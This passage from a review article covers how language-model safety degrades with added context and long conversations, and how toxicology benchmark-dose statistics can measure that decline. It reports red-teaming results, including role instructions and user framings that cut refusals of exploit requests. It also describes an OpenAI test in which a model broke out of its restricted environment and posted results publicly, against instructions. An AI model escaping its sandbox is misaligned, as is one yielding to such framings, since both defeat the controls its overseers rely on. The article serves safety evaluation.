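The content also mattered less than expected. Harmless questions and answers led to about as many unsafe answers as harmful examples did, and in the Llama models they led to more at every length. In some Llama models, meaningless placeholder text was as effective as harmful examples at producing unsafe answers. With ordinary essays, the first peak came later, at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

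The main experiments also included a role instruction designed to weaken the model's safeguards, so these curves don't show how harmless text affects a model in normal use. When Kim and colleagues replaced the role instruction with a plain instruction to be helpful, the early peak and the fall mostly disappeared, and only the late rise remained. The early part of the curve therefore seems to show how added text changes the effect of the role instruction. One hypothesis is that the fall occurs because the added text dilutes that instruction.

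The choice of requests also affects how to interpret the late rise. Kim and colleagues used 50 harmful requests, after removing any that models answered under the plain instruction with no examples, so the background rate is close to zero by design. If long text randomly makes some responses safer and others less safe, a test that starts with only refusals will show only the changes that make responses less safe. A fairer test would include requests that the model sometimes answers.

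Fifty requests is also a small sample, so each one accounts for two percentage points. Kim and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with the examples in a different order, but used the same 50 requests each time. Their error bars therefore show how much the order of the examples matters, but not how much the results would change with different requests.

Some of the late rise may come from a loss of ability. The judge mainly checked whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so it could count a confused reply that didn't refuse as unsafe. Confused replies are more likely near 128,000 tokens, which is about the longest input these models can take. As in the padding tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, matched harmless requests would show how much of the change comes from lost ability.

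Kim and colleagues also compared two measures of the response. As they added examples, Llama-3.1-8B assigned steadily higher probability to harmful answers written in advance, but the rate of unsafe answers it generated stayed near zero over most of the range.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies agree more about relevant text than about unrelated text.

| Study | Text added | Effect of relevant text | Effect of unrelated text |
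|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Up to five Wikipedia passages in the main test | Less safe in most models | No test |
| *RAG-Safety-Bench* | Wikipedia documents | Depends on the model if the answer is missing | Safest condition |
| Lu and colleagues | About 5,400 words from the web | Least safe condition | Safer than relevant text, but only slightly in Llama models |
| Nawal and colleagues | One web page | Less safe in all eight open models | Close to no page |
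| Yu and colleagues | One or more Wikipedia documents | Less safe, mostly from the first document | No test |
| Kim and colleagues | Up to 128,000 tokens | No test with relevant documents | Less safe at some lengths |

The studies of unrelated text disagree much less when results from the role instruction are excluded. Under the plain instruction, Kim and colleagues saw mainly a rise near 128,000 tokens. *RAG-Safety-Bench* and Nawal and colleagues found no harm from unrelated documents, but they did not test near that length, so the findings are compatible. Short unrelated text may have little effect while very long text has a large one.

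Safety may also depend on whether the model treats the text as a source to answer from. A model that does so can avoid a harmful request by saying that the documents don't contain the answer. Kim and colleagues used text that was not meant as a source, so their models had no such reason to stop. The same unrelated text could therefore make a model look safer in one study and less safe in another. To check this, a tester could give a model the same text and requests twice, telling it to use the text as a source in one run and saying nothing about it in the other.

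Neither explanation fully accounts for the Llama results in the study by Lu and colleagues. Random words made these models much less safe at about 5,400 words, far below 128,000 tokens. The requests were also often open-ended tasks, such as brainstorming or role-play, that a model can do without a source. Llama models may be unusually sensitive to long text, since Kim and colleagues found that harmless examples affected them more than harmful ones did.

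The evidence is strongest for relevant text, because Lu and colleagues kept the length constant and Nawal and colleagues kept the request and the tool the same. The evidence that length alone weakens refusals is less certain, because it comes from fewer models and the effect is harder to separate from a loss of ability. Relevant and unrelated text should therefore have separate dose-response curves. A combined curve could hide a large effect of relevant text at low doses, or an effect of unrelated text that appears only at high doses.

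### A few sentences can be enough

Most of these results come from models that are more than a year old. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on cybersecurity requests. For each of the benchmark's 430 software vulnerabilities, the model has to find and explain the flaw, demonstrate it, and turn it into a working attack. Requests for explanations and low-risk demonstrations count as safe, and the rest count as risky.

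For 50 of the vulnerabilities, Saebo and colleagues put a few sentences about who the user was or why they wanted help before the request. They tried four such framings on five models. Three barely changed, but the other two changed in opposite directions.

| Model | Measure | No framing | With a framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Safe requests it helped with | 53.4% | 37.0–50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Risky requests it refused | 54.5% | 20.8–50.6% |

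Claude Opus 5.5 refused all the risky requests with or without a framing, so the added sentences only made it less useful. GPT-5.6 Terra became less safe. With the framing that affected it most, it refused 16 of 77 risky requests, down from 42 without one. Saebo and colleagues ran each test only once, so the smaller changes could be due to chance, but a drop that large almost certainly isn't.

Token count is a poor measure of dose for text like this. When GPT-5.6 Terra kept its full session from the earlier steps on each vulnerability, its total refusals across the 50 vulnerabilities fell only from 44 to 41. A few sentences about the user's purpose had a bigger effect despite being far shorter, presumably because they changed what the request appeared to be for. A tester could keep such sentences the same at every dose, or treat each framing as a separate condition.

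In the main tests, 99.5% of the refusals recorded for the seven closed models came from the provider's content filters or from a switch to another model. A framing could therefore change the result by affecting the filter, without changing how the model itself would respond. For a commercial product, a dose-response curve describes the model and its filters together, and it could change whenever the provider updates either one.

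## How safety changes over long conversations and agent runs

In most of the experiments so far, testers chose the added text in advance, but in a conversation the model writes much of that text. Each answer joins the context and can influence the next one, so the response at one turn becomes part of the dose at the next.

Suppose a user makes a harmful request at turn 5. The model's reply stays in the context as an example of either compliance or refusal, so two runs of the same model on the same script can have different doses from turn 6 onwards. Real users add more variation, because after a refusal they may rephrase, change the subject or leave. In an agent run, an early action can also change the files or accounts that later steps depend on.

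A tester can remove this variation by giving every model the same finished transcript and recording only the next answer. Each model then receives the same dose, but the earlier answers may be unlike anything it would have written. In its GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI describes safety tests that are typically very long conversations seeded with bad answers from past models. Such tests measure how well a model recovers once a conversation has gone wrong, but testers need live conversations to measure how often that happens.

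### Prohibitions and requirements

Gamage ran 4,416 trials, in each of which one of 12 models worked through a scripted software-debugging job. At turn 2, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for an incident report, and a program checked it against all eight rules. Nearly every combination of model, turn and condition had about 30 trials.

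Mistral Large 3 had the largest fall in compliance with any one rule, measured in the condition with no text added to the conversation.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
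| No headers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 97% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No use of "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 100% |

The data support a narrower claim than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements hold. Only two of the five prohibitions decayed badly in this model. In Qwen 3.5, compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10%, while the other prohibitions stayed at 90% or above. Compliance with one requirement, to end every response with an audit tag, never got above 47% in Qwen.

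Models tend to use bullet points in reports unless told otherwise, so the strength of this habit may matter more than whether the rule is a prohibition. Gamage tried to rule out differences in difficulty by comparing the bullet-point rule with the incident-number rule, labelling both hard, but copying a fixed number into a report is arguably easy.

Compliance did not decay in some models. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in 2 of 363 trials, and Gamage could not establish why. Nemotron 120B's compliance with the bullet-point rule dropped from 77% to 43% by turn 10 but recovered to 63% by turn 25. For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether each report broke any rule. Between turns 5 and 25, the share of reports that did so rose from 3% to 47% in Llama 3.3 70B and from 23% to 70% in Claude 3 Haiku. The share showed no clear trend in GPT-4.1, and GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every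 trial, even at turn 5.

None of the eight rules concerns safety. Gamage argues that they resemble the security rules companies give their agents, such as never revealing a password, because both are prohibitions the agent reads in its context. But developers may well train models to protect passwords, and they have little reason to train them to avoid bullet points. Gamage proposes testing security rules directly in the next experiment.

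### Length, content and imitation

Gamage ran a second condition with descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, to test whether added text speeds up the decay. A third condition replaced them with 20 neutral tool descriptions of similar length. The number of tokens would be the likely cause if the neutral descriptions sped up the decay as much as the cloud-computing ones, and the content would be the cause if they had no effect.

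Gamage ran this padding control on only two models. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of reports that broke any rule averaged 33% with no added tools and 46% with the cloud-computing tools. In Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 19% to 27%. Gamage attributes 38% of the rise in Gemini, and none of the rise in Llama, to the number of tokens, which leaves the content to account for 62% of the rise in Gemini and all of it in Llama.

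Those percentages are less precise than they look. With 180 trials in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for Llama's rise is about −1 to 16 percentage points, so there may have been no effect to divide up. The control also counts failures of any rule, including the requirements, so it doesn't show why Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell.

The cloud-computing tools cut Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50% at turn 5. From turn 10 onwards, compliance with the tools was the same as without them or slightly higher. If length alone were the cause, another 10,000 tokens should have lowered compliance at those turns too.

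Imitation could explain this. When a model includes the incident number in one response, that response becomes an example for the next. Avoiding bullet points sets no such example, but once a response contains a bulleted list, the model may copy it. Gamage prefers a different explanation, attention dilution, in which the policy file from turn 2 competes for attention with more and more text, but acknowledges that the study's design can't separate the two. A tester could separate them by editing the history so that every earlier answer obeys the rules. Any decay that remained could not come from copying earlier violations.

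### Repeating the rules

If rules lose influence as they get further back in the conversation, repeating them should help. Gamage states in the abstract that repetition restores compliance, but reports no trials of it. Gamage instead recommends an interval for repeating the rules, based on the turn at which compliance with a rule falls to 50%. Gamage calls this the safe turn depth and estimates it by linear interpolation between the tested turns on either side. For the bullet-point rule, it is 10.6 turns in Mistral and 7.1 in Qwen.

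The safe turn depth resembles a benchmark dose set at a very high failure rate. Half of the reports break the rule at that depth, so "safe" is a poor name for it. The estimate for Mistral is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0 to 16.7 turns. Qwen's figure applies only without the added tools. When the tools were added, its compliance was already down to 10% at turn 5.

Repeating the rules may help only a little. Mistral used bullet points in 27% of its reports at turn 5, only three turns after the rule against them appeared, so a reminder might only bring it back to that level. Earlier violations would also stay in the context, where the model could copy them. But the warnings that Anil and colleagues placed around their compliance examples were very effective, so reminders are worth testing properly. The test would compare conversations with the rules repeated, with neutral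 text of the same length added at the same turns, and with nothing added.

### Hazard and survival

Gamage's main results show how often a rule fails at a given turn, but not when each conversation first goes wrong. Medical researchers have a method for questions of this kind, survival analysis, which they use to study the time until a patient dies or relapses. For a conversation, let T be the turn of the first failure. The hazard at turn t is the probability of failing at that turn for conversations that have not failed earlier:

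h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The survival function is the probability of getting through turn t without any failure. To survive three turns, a conversation has to survive each of them in order, so the probabilities multiply:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If the hazard is 2% at every turn, 98% of conversations have had no failure after the first turn, and about 96% have had none after the second. After 30 turns, about 55% (0.98³⁰) have had no failure. The other 45% have had at least one, even though the model is as safe at turn 30 as it was at turn 1.

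A rising cumulative failure rate doesn't prove that safety is eroding, because a conversation that has failed once stays in the count, so the rate can never fall. In this invented comparison, three models end with almost the same cumulative failure rate.

| Hazard per turn (turns 1–10, 11–20, 21–30) | Failed by turn 10 | Failed by turn 20 | Failed by turn 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 2%, 2%, 2% | 18% | 33% | 45% |
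| Rising: 0.5%, 1.5%, 4% | 5% | 18% | 46% |
| Falling: 4%, 1.5%, 0.5% | 34% | 43% | 46% |

Only the second model becomes less safe as the conversation goes on. Limiting conversations to 10 turns would avoid most of that model's failures but only about a quarter of the third model's.

The share of unsafe answers at each turn can also mislead, because it can rise even when conversations that are still safe become no riskier. Suppose a model that has not yet failed has a 2% chance of giving an unsafe answer at each turn, while one that has already failed has a 30% chance because it copies its earlier unsafe answers. The share of unsafe answers then rises from 2% at turn 1 to about 14% at turn 30. The whole rise comes from conversations that had already failed, so a tester should report first failures and repeat failures separately.

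Differences between conversations can also distort the hazard. If half of a set of conversations have a constant hazard of 10% and the rest have one of 1%, the average hazard is 5.5% at turn 1. By turn 20, most of the risky conversations have failed and dropped out, so the average falls to 2.3% even though the model hasn't become safer in any conversation. The same selection can hide a real decline in safety, so it helps to run each scenario many times and estimate its hazard separately.

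### Conversations that end early

Many conversations end before any failure. Survival analysis calls these censored: the tester knows that the first failure had not happened by the last turn, but not when it would have happened. The usual method for including them is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each turn it divides the number of failures, d, by the number of conversations still running without a failure, n, and multiplies the survival probabilities together:

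S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all turns up to t

Suppose that 10 of 100 conversations fail at turn 5 and another 40 end there without failing. Of the remaining 50, 5 fail at turn 6. The estimated survival through turn 6 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the estimated failure rate is 19%. Counting 15 failures among all 100 conversations would give 15%, which treats the 40 that ended early as if they had survived turn 6. Leaving those 40 out would give 15 of 60, or 25%.

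The estimator assumes that conversations that ended would have failed as often as those that continued. Real users may break this assumption, for example by leaving after a refusal but staying when the model seems close to complying. Simulated conversations of a fixed length avoid the problem.

### What different studies count as a failure

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator to safety. It scored each answer from −3 to 3, counted the first score below 2 as the failure, and censored conversations at 10 turns. Models given the paper's added safety training lasted more turns before failing than the original models, whose survival often fell below 50%. *TAF-MED* (2026) tests requests for medical advice from users who say they plan to treat themselves. It reports the probability of an unsafe answer at turn 2 after a safe one at turn 1, which is the hazard h(2), and at turn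 3 after two safe ones, which is h(3). Models that fail more scenarios at turn 1 have fewer left, so their later hazards are measured on different and probably easier scenarios.

Other studies use the same mathematics for failures that have little to do with safety. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) asked nine models factual questions, kept the conversations in which the first answer was right, and then challenged the model up to eight times. They counted the first wrong answer as the failure. The data cover 36,951 turns.

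Li and colleagues found that an abrupt change from one user message to the next was associated with a much higher hazard of failure, almost five times as high in GPT-4o. Gradual change, added up over the conversation, seemed protective. This second finding is doubtful, partly because the paper elsewhere describes the conversations with the most accumulated change as the high-risk group, which failed after about four rounds. Abrupt changes may also reflect the kind of pressure applied, since the follow-up messages ranged from mild questions to emotional appeals.

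The practical result is more convincing. Li and colleagues used a fitted survival model to estimate, at each turn, the risk of failure within the next two turns. In 140 test conversations, the model raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, and a false alert in 19% of those that didn't. The median warning came two turns before the failure. A similar monitor for unsafe answers could switch a risky conversation to a more careful model, but someone would first have to fit the monitor to safety data.

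*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measured harmful assistance by agents. It counted how many separate strategies a simulated user tried until an agent first completed every stage of an illicit plan, which was the study's definition of failure. The user could try up to 10 strategies, each lasting up to 10 turns. A rising failure curve therefore shows how quickly repeated testing finds a failure, but not how safety changes within one long conversation.

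The main summary measure adds up the share of tasks in which testers have found a failure after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. If they find failures in 60% of one agent's tasks, always with the first strategy, the total is 6.0. If they find failures in 60% of another agent's tasks, but only with the tenth strategy, the total is 0.6. The testers' final success rate would be 60% for both agents.

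The study also found that average harm scores on AgentHarm were higher with this procedure than with a single prompt asking for the whole task. They rose from 16% to 32% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 24% to 34% in GPT-5.1 and from 35% to 73% in Qwen3-Next. Part of the increase comes from comparing the best of up to 10 attempts with a single attempt, since the best of 10 would usually score higher even if each attempt were no more effective than the single prompt. Talokar and colleagues also found that a safety instruction in the prompt lowered Qwen3-Next's harm scores by an average of 37%, but its scores on harmless tasks by only 6%.

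The largest of these studies, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), measured the mildest failure. It ran 84,540 trials of a game based on the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. An agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for a larger one. About one in six agents failed by taking the small reward early.

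The hazard was highest at the first step, when about 6% of agents took the reward, compared with an average of about 0.7% per step afterwards. The pattern varied by model. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, GPT-OSS-20B failed mostly at the start, and Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small had a second period of risk near the end. A limit on the number of steps would help only with late failures. The hazard also depended on the agent's role. The odds of failing at any step were 8.65 times as high for agents told to act as a child as for those told to act as an adult.

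### Judging whole conversations and runs

Even a model with a constant hazard is more likely to fail in a longer run. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the persistence of a model built for long tasks gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted. In one internal test, the model had instructions to share its results only on Slack. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted the results publicly on GitHub.

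OpenAI also found that a sequence of steps could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved, even if each step looked acceptable. It paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the full sequence of actions and can stop the session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gave no counts, and a replayed run doesn't always take the same course as the original.

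Testers who use a trajectory monitor should record failures both for each action and for the whole run. Scoring only the actions can miss a harmful plan whose steps all pass, but a single score for the run doesn't show the turn at which it went wrong, which testers need to calculate a hazard. To score the whole run, though, the judge has to read a long input, which can make it less accurate.

For chatbots, the closest equivalent is ChatGPT's training to take earlier signs of distress into account, which OpenAI described in May 2026. The training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harming others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 30% to 45% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI's October 2026 system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, has separate sections for multi-turn jailbreaks and for mental-health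 conversations with adversarial simulated users.

Independent tests suggest that newer models do better in long conversations but still have trouble with risk that builds gradually. The company Mpathic tested six leading models with 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the signs of risk were subtle or emerged slowly.

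Transluce, a research organisation, published a much larger test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations, averaging roughly 20 messages each, between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model versions. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These figures describe whole conversations, so a model that fails immediately can have the same rate as one that fails only at the end. Transluce has released the transcripts, so a researcher could score them turn by turn to find out whether early or late failures are more common.

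## Running the experiment and computing a benchmark dose

The EPA's 2012 guidance and the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) set out the steps for computing the benchmark dose of a chemical. Most of the steps apply to language models unchanged, but harmful requests differ from laboratory rats in ways that can make the result look more precise than it is.

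All the examples use the same invented data set, in which a tester sends a model 200 harmful requests at each of five doses of filler and counts the unsafe answers.

| Added tokens | Unsafe answers out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 4% |
| 32,000 | 24 | 12% |
| 128,000 | 70 | 35% |

### Choosing the benchmark response

Before the first run, the tester should write down the request set, the doses, the controls and the benchmark response (BMR), which is the size of effect that defines the benchmark dose. A tester who picks the BMR after seeing the results can choose one that makes a model look better or worse. More and colleagues advise against raising the BMR afterwards to get a more precise answer.

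There are two ways to express the effect. If P(d) is the unsafe rate at dose d and P(0) is the background rate,

added risk = P(d) − P(0)

extra risk = [P(d) − P(0)] / [1 − P(0)]

With a background rate of 1%, an added risk of 10% means a rate of 11% and an extra risk of 10% means 10.9%, so the two measures hardly differ. With a background rate of 40%, the added risk gives 50% and the extra risk gives 46%. With a background rate of 95%, an added risk of 10% is impossible, while an extra risk of 10% means a rate of 95.5%. More and colleagues prefer extra risk, which is the increase as a share of the requests that the model would otherwise have handled safely.

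The EPA recommends always reporting the dose for 10% extra risk so that readers can compare chemicals, but says that 10% is "not a default BMR". The figure comes from animal research, where 10% is about the smallest effect that most cancer studies can detect. For severe effects, the EPA suggests that 5% or less may be appropriate, and studies of people typically use 1%.

Collecting several thousand answers from a model is far easier than raising several thousand rats for a toxicology study, so a BMR of 1% is often practical. It may also be better for requests where a single unsafe answer could do great harm. But 200 requests per dose are too few for a 1% BMR, because a rise from two unsafe answers to four could easily be chance.

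### Where to put the doses

The most useful dose is one that produces a response near the BMR. The EPA guidance describes a simulation by Kavlock and colleagues (1996), who varied the number, spacing and size of the dose groups in studies of birth defects. The most precise results came from designs in which two doses produced responses above the background rate, one of them near the BMR. In those designs, doubling the group size from 10 to 20 litters made almost no difference. In the worst designs, only one group had a raised response, and that response was far above the BMR.

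In the example, the 32,000-token group has a rate of 12%, close to the target of 10.9%. A tester rarely knows in advance which dose will produce the target rate, so a small pilot study is worth running. It might use 30 requests at widely spaced doses, and the main study could then put two or three doses around the point where the pilot's rate reached the BMR. Using different requests for the pilot keeps its chance results out of the main study.

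More and colleagues recommend adding dose levels without increasing the total number of animals. Fitting their curves requires at least four doses, including zero, unless the analyst brings in outside information. To check whether the data can support a curve at all, they suggest comparing the doses in pairs and looking for at least three groups whose responses clearly differ. The example passes this check, with responses of 1%, 12% and 35%.

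The benchmark dose is hard to locate when every dose above zero gives about the same raised response. The whole rise then happens below the lowest nonzero dose, and the EPA warns that the benchmark dose could be just under that dose or orders of magnitude lower. A test of retrieved documents could easily produce such data, since most of the loss of safety that Yu and colleagues measured came with the first document. No choice of curve solves this problem, so the tester has to run smaller doses.

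### Running the doses

Each run should use new filler text, drawn at random from the same collection at every dose. If the tester used one text for all the 32,000-token runs and another for all the 128,000-token runs, a difference between the texts would look like an effect of length. The tester should also randomize the order of the runs. A provider can update a commercial product during a test, and if the longest inputs all ran last, the effect of the update would look like an effect of length.

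The tester runs the controls alongside the dosed groups, including the zero-dose group, the matched benign tasks, and a neutral-text arm if the added text is not filler. The tester should also ask for several answers to at least some of the requests at every dose, including zero. Repeats show how much of the variation comes from the model's random choice of words and how much comes from differences between requests. The confidence limits depend on both amounts.

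### Five curves for the same data

Nobody knows the true shape of a dose-response curve for refusals, so the tester fits several. These five are common in toxicology.

| Curve | Unsafe rate at dose d |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + exp(−a − b d)) |
| Probit | Φ(a + b d) |
| Log-logistic | g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−a − b ln d)) |
| Log-probit | g + (1 − g) Φ(a + b ln d) |
| Weibull | g + (1 − g) (1 − exp(−c d^b)) |

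Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, and a, b, c and g are constants determined by the fit. In the last three curves, g is the background rate. The log-logistic and log-probit curves use the logarithm of the dose, so multiplying the dose by a given factor always adds the same amount to the input of the S-shaped function.

The usual method of fitting is maximum likelihood, which finds the constants that make the observed counts most probable. It uses the counts themselves, because 12% of 200 answers is much stronger evidence than 12% of 25. The tester then sets the extra risk equal to the BMR and solves for the dose. Fang, Piegorsch and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Model-Averaged Benchmark Dose Analysis Via Reparameterized Quantal-Response Models*, give the solution for eight curves, including these five. For the log-logistic, it is

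BMD = exp( [ln(BMR / (1 − BMR)) − a] / b )

Fitting all five to the example gives these results.

| Curve | Predicted at zero (observed: 2) | Predicted at 32,000 (observed: 24) | p-value of fit | AIC above the lowest | BMD, 10% extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 6.6 | 12.9 | 0.001 | 13.8 | 67,000 |
| Probit | 6.1 | 13.6 | 0.004 | 11.4 | 61,000 |
| Log-logistic | 1.9 | 24.0 | 0.98 | 0 | 28,300 |
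| Log-probit | 2.2 | 25.6 | 0.89 | 0.2 | 26,900 |
| Weibull | 1.8 | 23.4 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 29,000 |

The p-value is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the curve were correct. The EPA recommends rejecting curves with a p-value below 0.1, a stricter test of fit than the usual 0.05. It also recommends plotting each curve against the data and calculating scaled residuals, which are the differences between observed and predicted counts divided by their standard errors. A residual above 2 or below -2 warrants further examination. At 32,000 tokens, the logistic curve's residual is 3.2 and the probit's is 2.9.

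These two curves fit poorly because they depend on the dose itself rather than its logarithm. To reach 35% at 128,000 tokens, they must start too high and pass well below the data at 32,000. They put the benchmark dose above 60,000 tokens, although the model's extra risk was already above 10% at 32,000. A tester who fitted only a logistic curve, the standard choice in much statistical software, would have overstated the safe range by a factor of two.

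AIC, the Akaike information criterion, compares curves while penalising complexity:

AIC = −2L + 2p

where L is the logarithm of the likelihood and p is the number of fitted constants. Lower is better. The log-logistic, log-probit and Weibull curves are within 0.2 of each other, so the data give no reason to prefer any of them.

At a BMR of 10%, the choice between those three curves hardly matters, because one tested dose produced nearly that response. At 1%, they give estimates of 2,800, 4,100 and 2,400 tokens, the largest 70% above the smallest. With a lower BMR, the result will depend mostly on the choice of curve unless there are more data at low doses.

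The best-fitting log-logistic curve has a background of 0.95% and a slope, b, of 1.03. Rounding these to 1% and 1 gives a simpler curve that fits almost as well, with d in thousands of tokens:

P(d) = 0.01 + 0.99 d / (d + 256)

The fitted model predicts 2.0, 3.5, 8.0, 24.0 and 68.0 unsafe answers, compared with the 2, 3, 8, 24 and 70 observed. The extra risk at dose d is d / (d + 256), with d in thousands of tokens. Setting this to 0.10 gives d = 25.6 / 0.9, or about 28.4 thousand tokens. Extra risk would reach 50% at d = 256, but this is twice the largest dose tested, so the data offer little support for that estimate.

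### Confidence limits

Another 200 requests would give slightly different counts and a different benchmark dose. The BMDL is the lower end of the range of doses that fit the data. It is usually a one-sided 95% limit, which means that if someone repeated the study many times, the true benchmark dose would lie below the BMDL in about 5% of the repeats. The BMDU is the matching upper limit.

The delta method is a quick way to calculate both. It estimates how uncertainty in the curve's constants carries over to the benchmark dose, by treating the formula for the dose as a straight line close to the fitted values. Working with the logarithm of the dose keeps the lower limit above zero. In the example, with the background held at 1% and every answer treated as independent, the standard error of ln(BMD) is about 0.17, so

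BMDL = 28.4 / exp(1.645 × 0.17) ≈ 21 thousand tokens

BMDU = 28.4 × exp(1.645 × 0.17) ≈ 38 thousand tokens

Estimating the background from the data as well accounts for uncertainty in its value and widens the range to about 20,000–40,000. The EPA generally prefers profile likelihood, which moves the benchmark dose away from its best-fit value, refits the other constants each time, and stops when the fit has worsened by a set amount. The resulting limits tend to be more reliable in small samples.

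Limits like these can also be used to compare designs. If the tester had spent the 200 runs at 2,000 tokens on a second group at 32,000, the range with a fixed background would have narrowed from 21,000–38,000 to about 22,000–36,000. The gain is small because the original design already had a dose in that range, and the change would have lost most of the information about very short additions.

More and colleagues list several signs that a benchmark dose is too uncertain to use without expert review. These include a BMD more than 20 times the BMDL, a BMDU more than 50 times the BMDL, and a BMD less than a tenth of the lowest dose tested. They say these cut-offs have no theoretical basis. The example is far from all three.

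Restricting a curve can also make the confidence limits look more precise than they are. The EPA advises testers to consider keeping the power b in the Weibull curve at 1 or more, because a lower value makes the curve infinitely steep at zero dose. The best-fitting value in the example is 0.94. Forcing it to 1 moves the benchmark dose only from 29,000 to 31,000 tokens, but raises the BMDL from 21,000 to 26,000. The extra precision comes from the restriction, not the data. The EPA warns that the true confidence level can be much lower than 95% in such cases, and asks analysts to report them.

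### One curve or an average

In the example, the three acceptable curves have BMDLs of 19,000 to 21,000 tokens when each estimates its own background. The EPA guidance says that when the BMDLs are close, the analyst may use the curve with the lowest AIC, which here is the log-logistic. When the BMDLs differ widely, the guidance suggests using the lowest one as a cautious choice.

An EPA example shows how much BMDLs can vary between curves that fit acceptably. A chemical affected 1 of 50 animals at zero dose, then 6 of 50, 15 of 49 and 20 of 45 at doses of 8, 21 and 60. The logistic and probit curves failed the test of fit, as they do here. The acceptable curves gave benchmark doses between 6.4 and 9.2, but their BMDLs ranged from 1.7 to 6.9. The lowest tested dose above zero already had a response close to the BMR, so the data did not determine the shape of the curve below that dose.

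Picking one curve ignores the uncertainty about which is right. Model averaging uses all of them and gives more weight to those that fit better. In its simplest form, each curve's weight is proportional to exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is its AIC minus the lowest AIC. The log-logistic, log-probit and Weibull curves then get about a third of the weight each, and the logistic and probit curves get 0.2% combined. The weighted average of the five benchmark doses is about 28,000 tokens.

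More and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version. The analyst starts with a prior weight for each curve, usually equal, and a prior distribution for its constants, which describes the values that seem plausible before the data come in. The data then update the weights:

weight of a curve ∝ prior weight × probability of the data under that curve

The probability here is an average over all the parameter values that the prior allows, so a curve that fits well only for a few unlikely values gets less weight. Each curve also gives a probability distribution for the benchmark dose. Mixing these distributions according to the weights gives one overall distribution, and the BMDL is the dose with 5% of the probability below it. Given the data and the priors, there is a 5% chance that the true benchmark dose is lower than this limit, which makes it a credible limit and easier to interpret than a confidence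 limit.

Averaging curves that all fit badly doesn't produce a good estimate, so More and colleagues first check that at least one candidate fits well. They compare the best candidate with a model that matches every observed rate exactly.

The priors can also include real knowledge. Fang, Piegorsch and Barnes (2014), in *Bayesian Benchmark Dose Analysis*, rewrite a common curve so that the benchmark dose is one of its constants. An expert can then state a median and a lower quartile for the benchmark dose, which is much easier than guessing a value for a or b. A tester who had measured the previous version of a model could use that result as a prior for the next one. This would be risky because a new round of safety training could change the benchmark dose a great deal, and a confident prior based on the old value would pull the estimate towards it. More and colleagues say that analysts should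 decide before running the analysis whether to use such a prior.

Testers can use the EPA's Benchmark Dose Software instead of writing their own. It is available as a website, a desktop program and a Python package called pybmds, which can process thousands of data sets in one batch. The software includes Bayesian model averaging for yes/no responses.

### Several answers to the same request

The calculation so far treats the 200 answers at each dose as independent. Suppose they are five answers to each of 40 requests. If the model answers a request unsafely once, it is more likely to do so again for that request, so a second answer adds less information than an answer to a new request. Statisticians call such data clustered. Toxicologists face the same problem with litters, because pups from one mother tend to respond alike.

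The size of the problem depends on the correlation ρ between answers to the same request and on the number of answers per request, m. Clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) ρ

With five answers per request and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the design effect is 3, so 200 answers are equivalent to about 67 independent ones. If the correlation is the same at every dose, the standard error of ln(BMD) grows by a factor of √3. The range of 21,000–38,000 tokens widens to 17,000–46,000, and the benchmark dose stays at 28,400.

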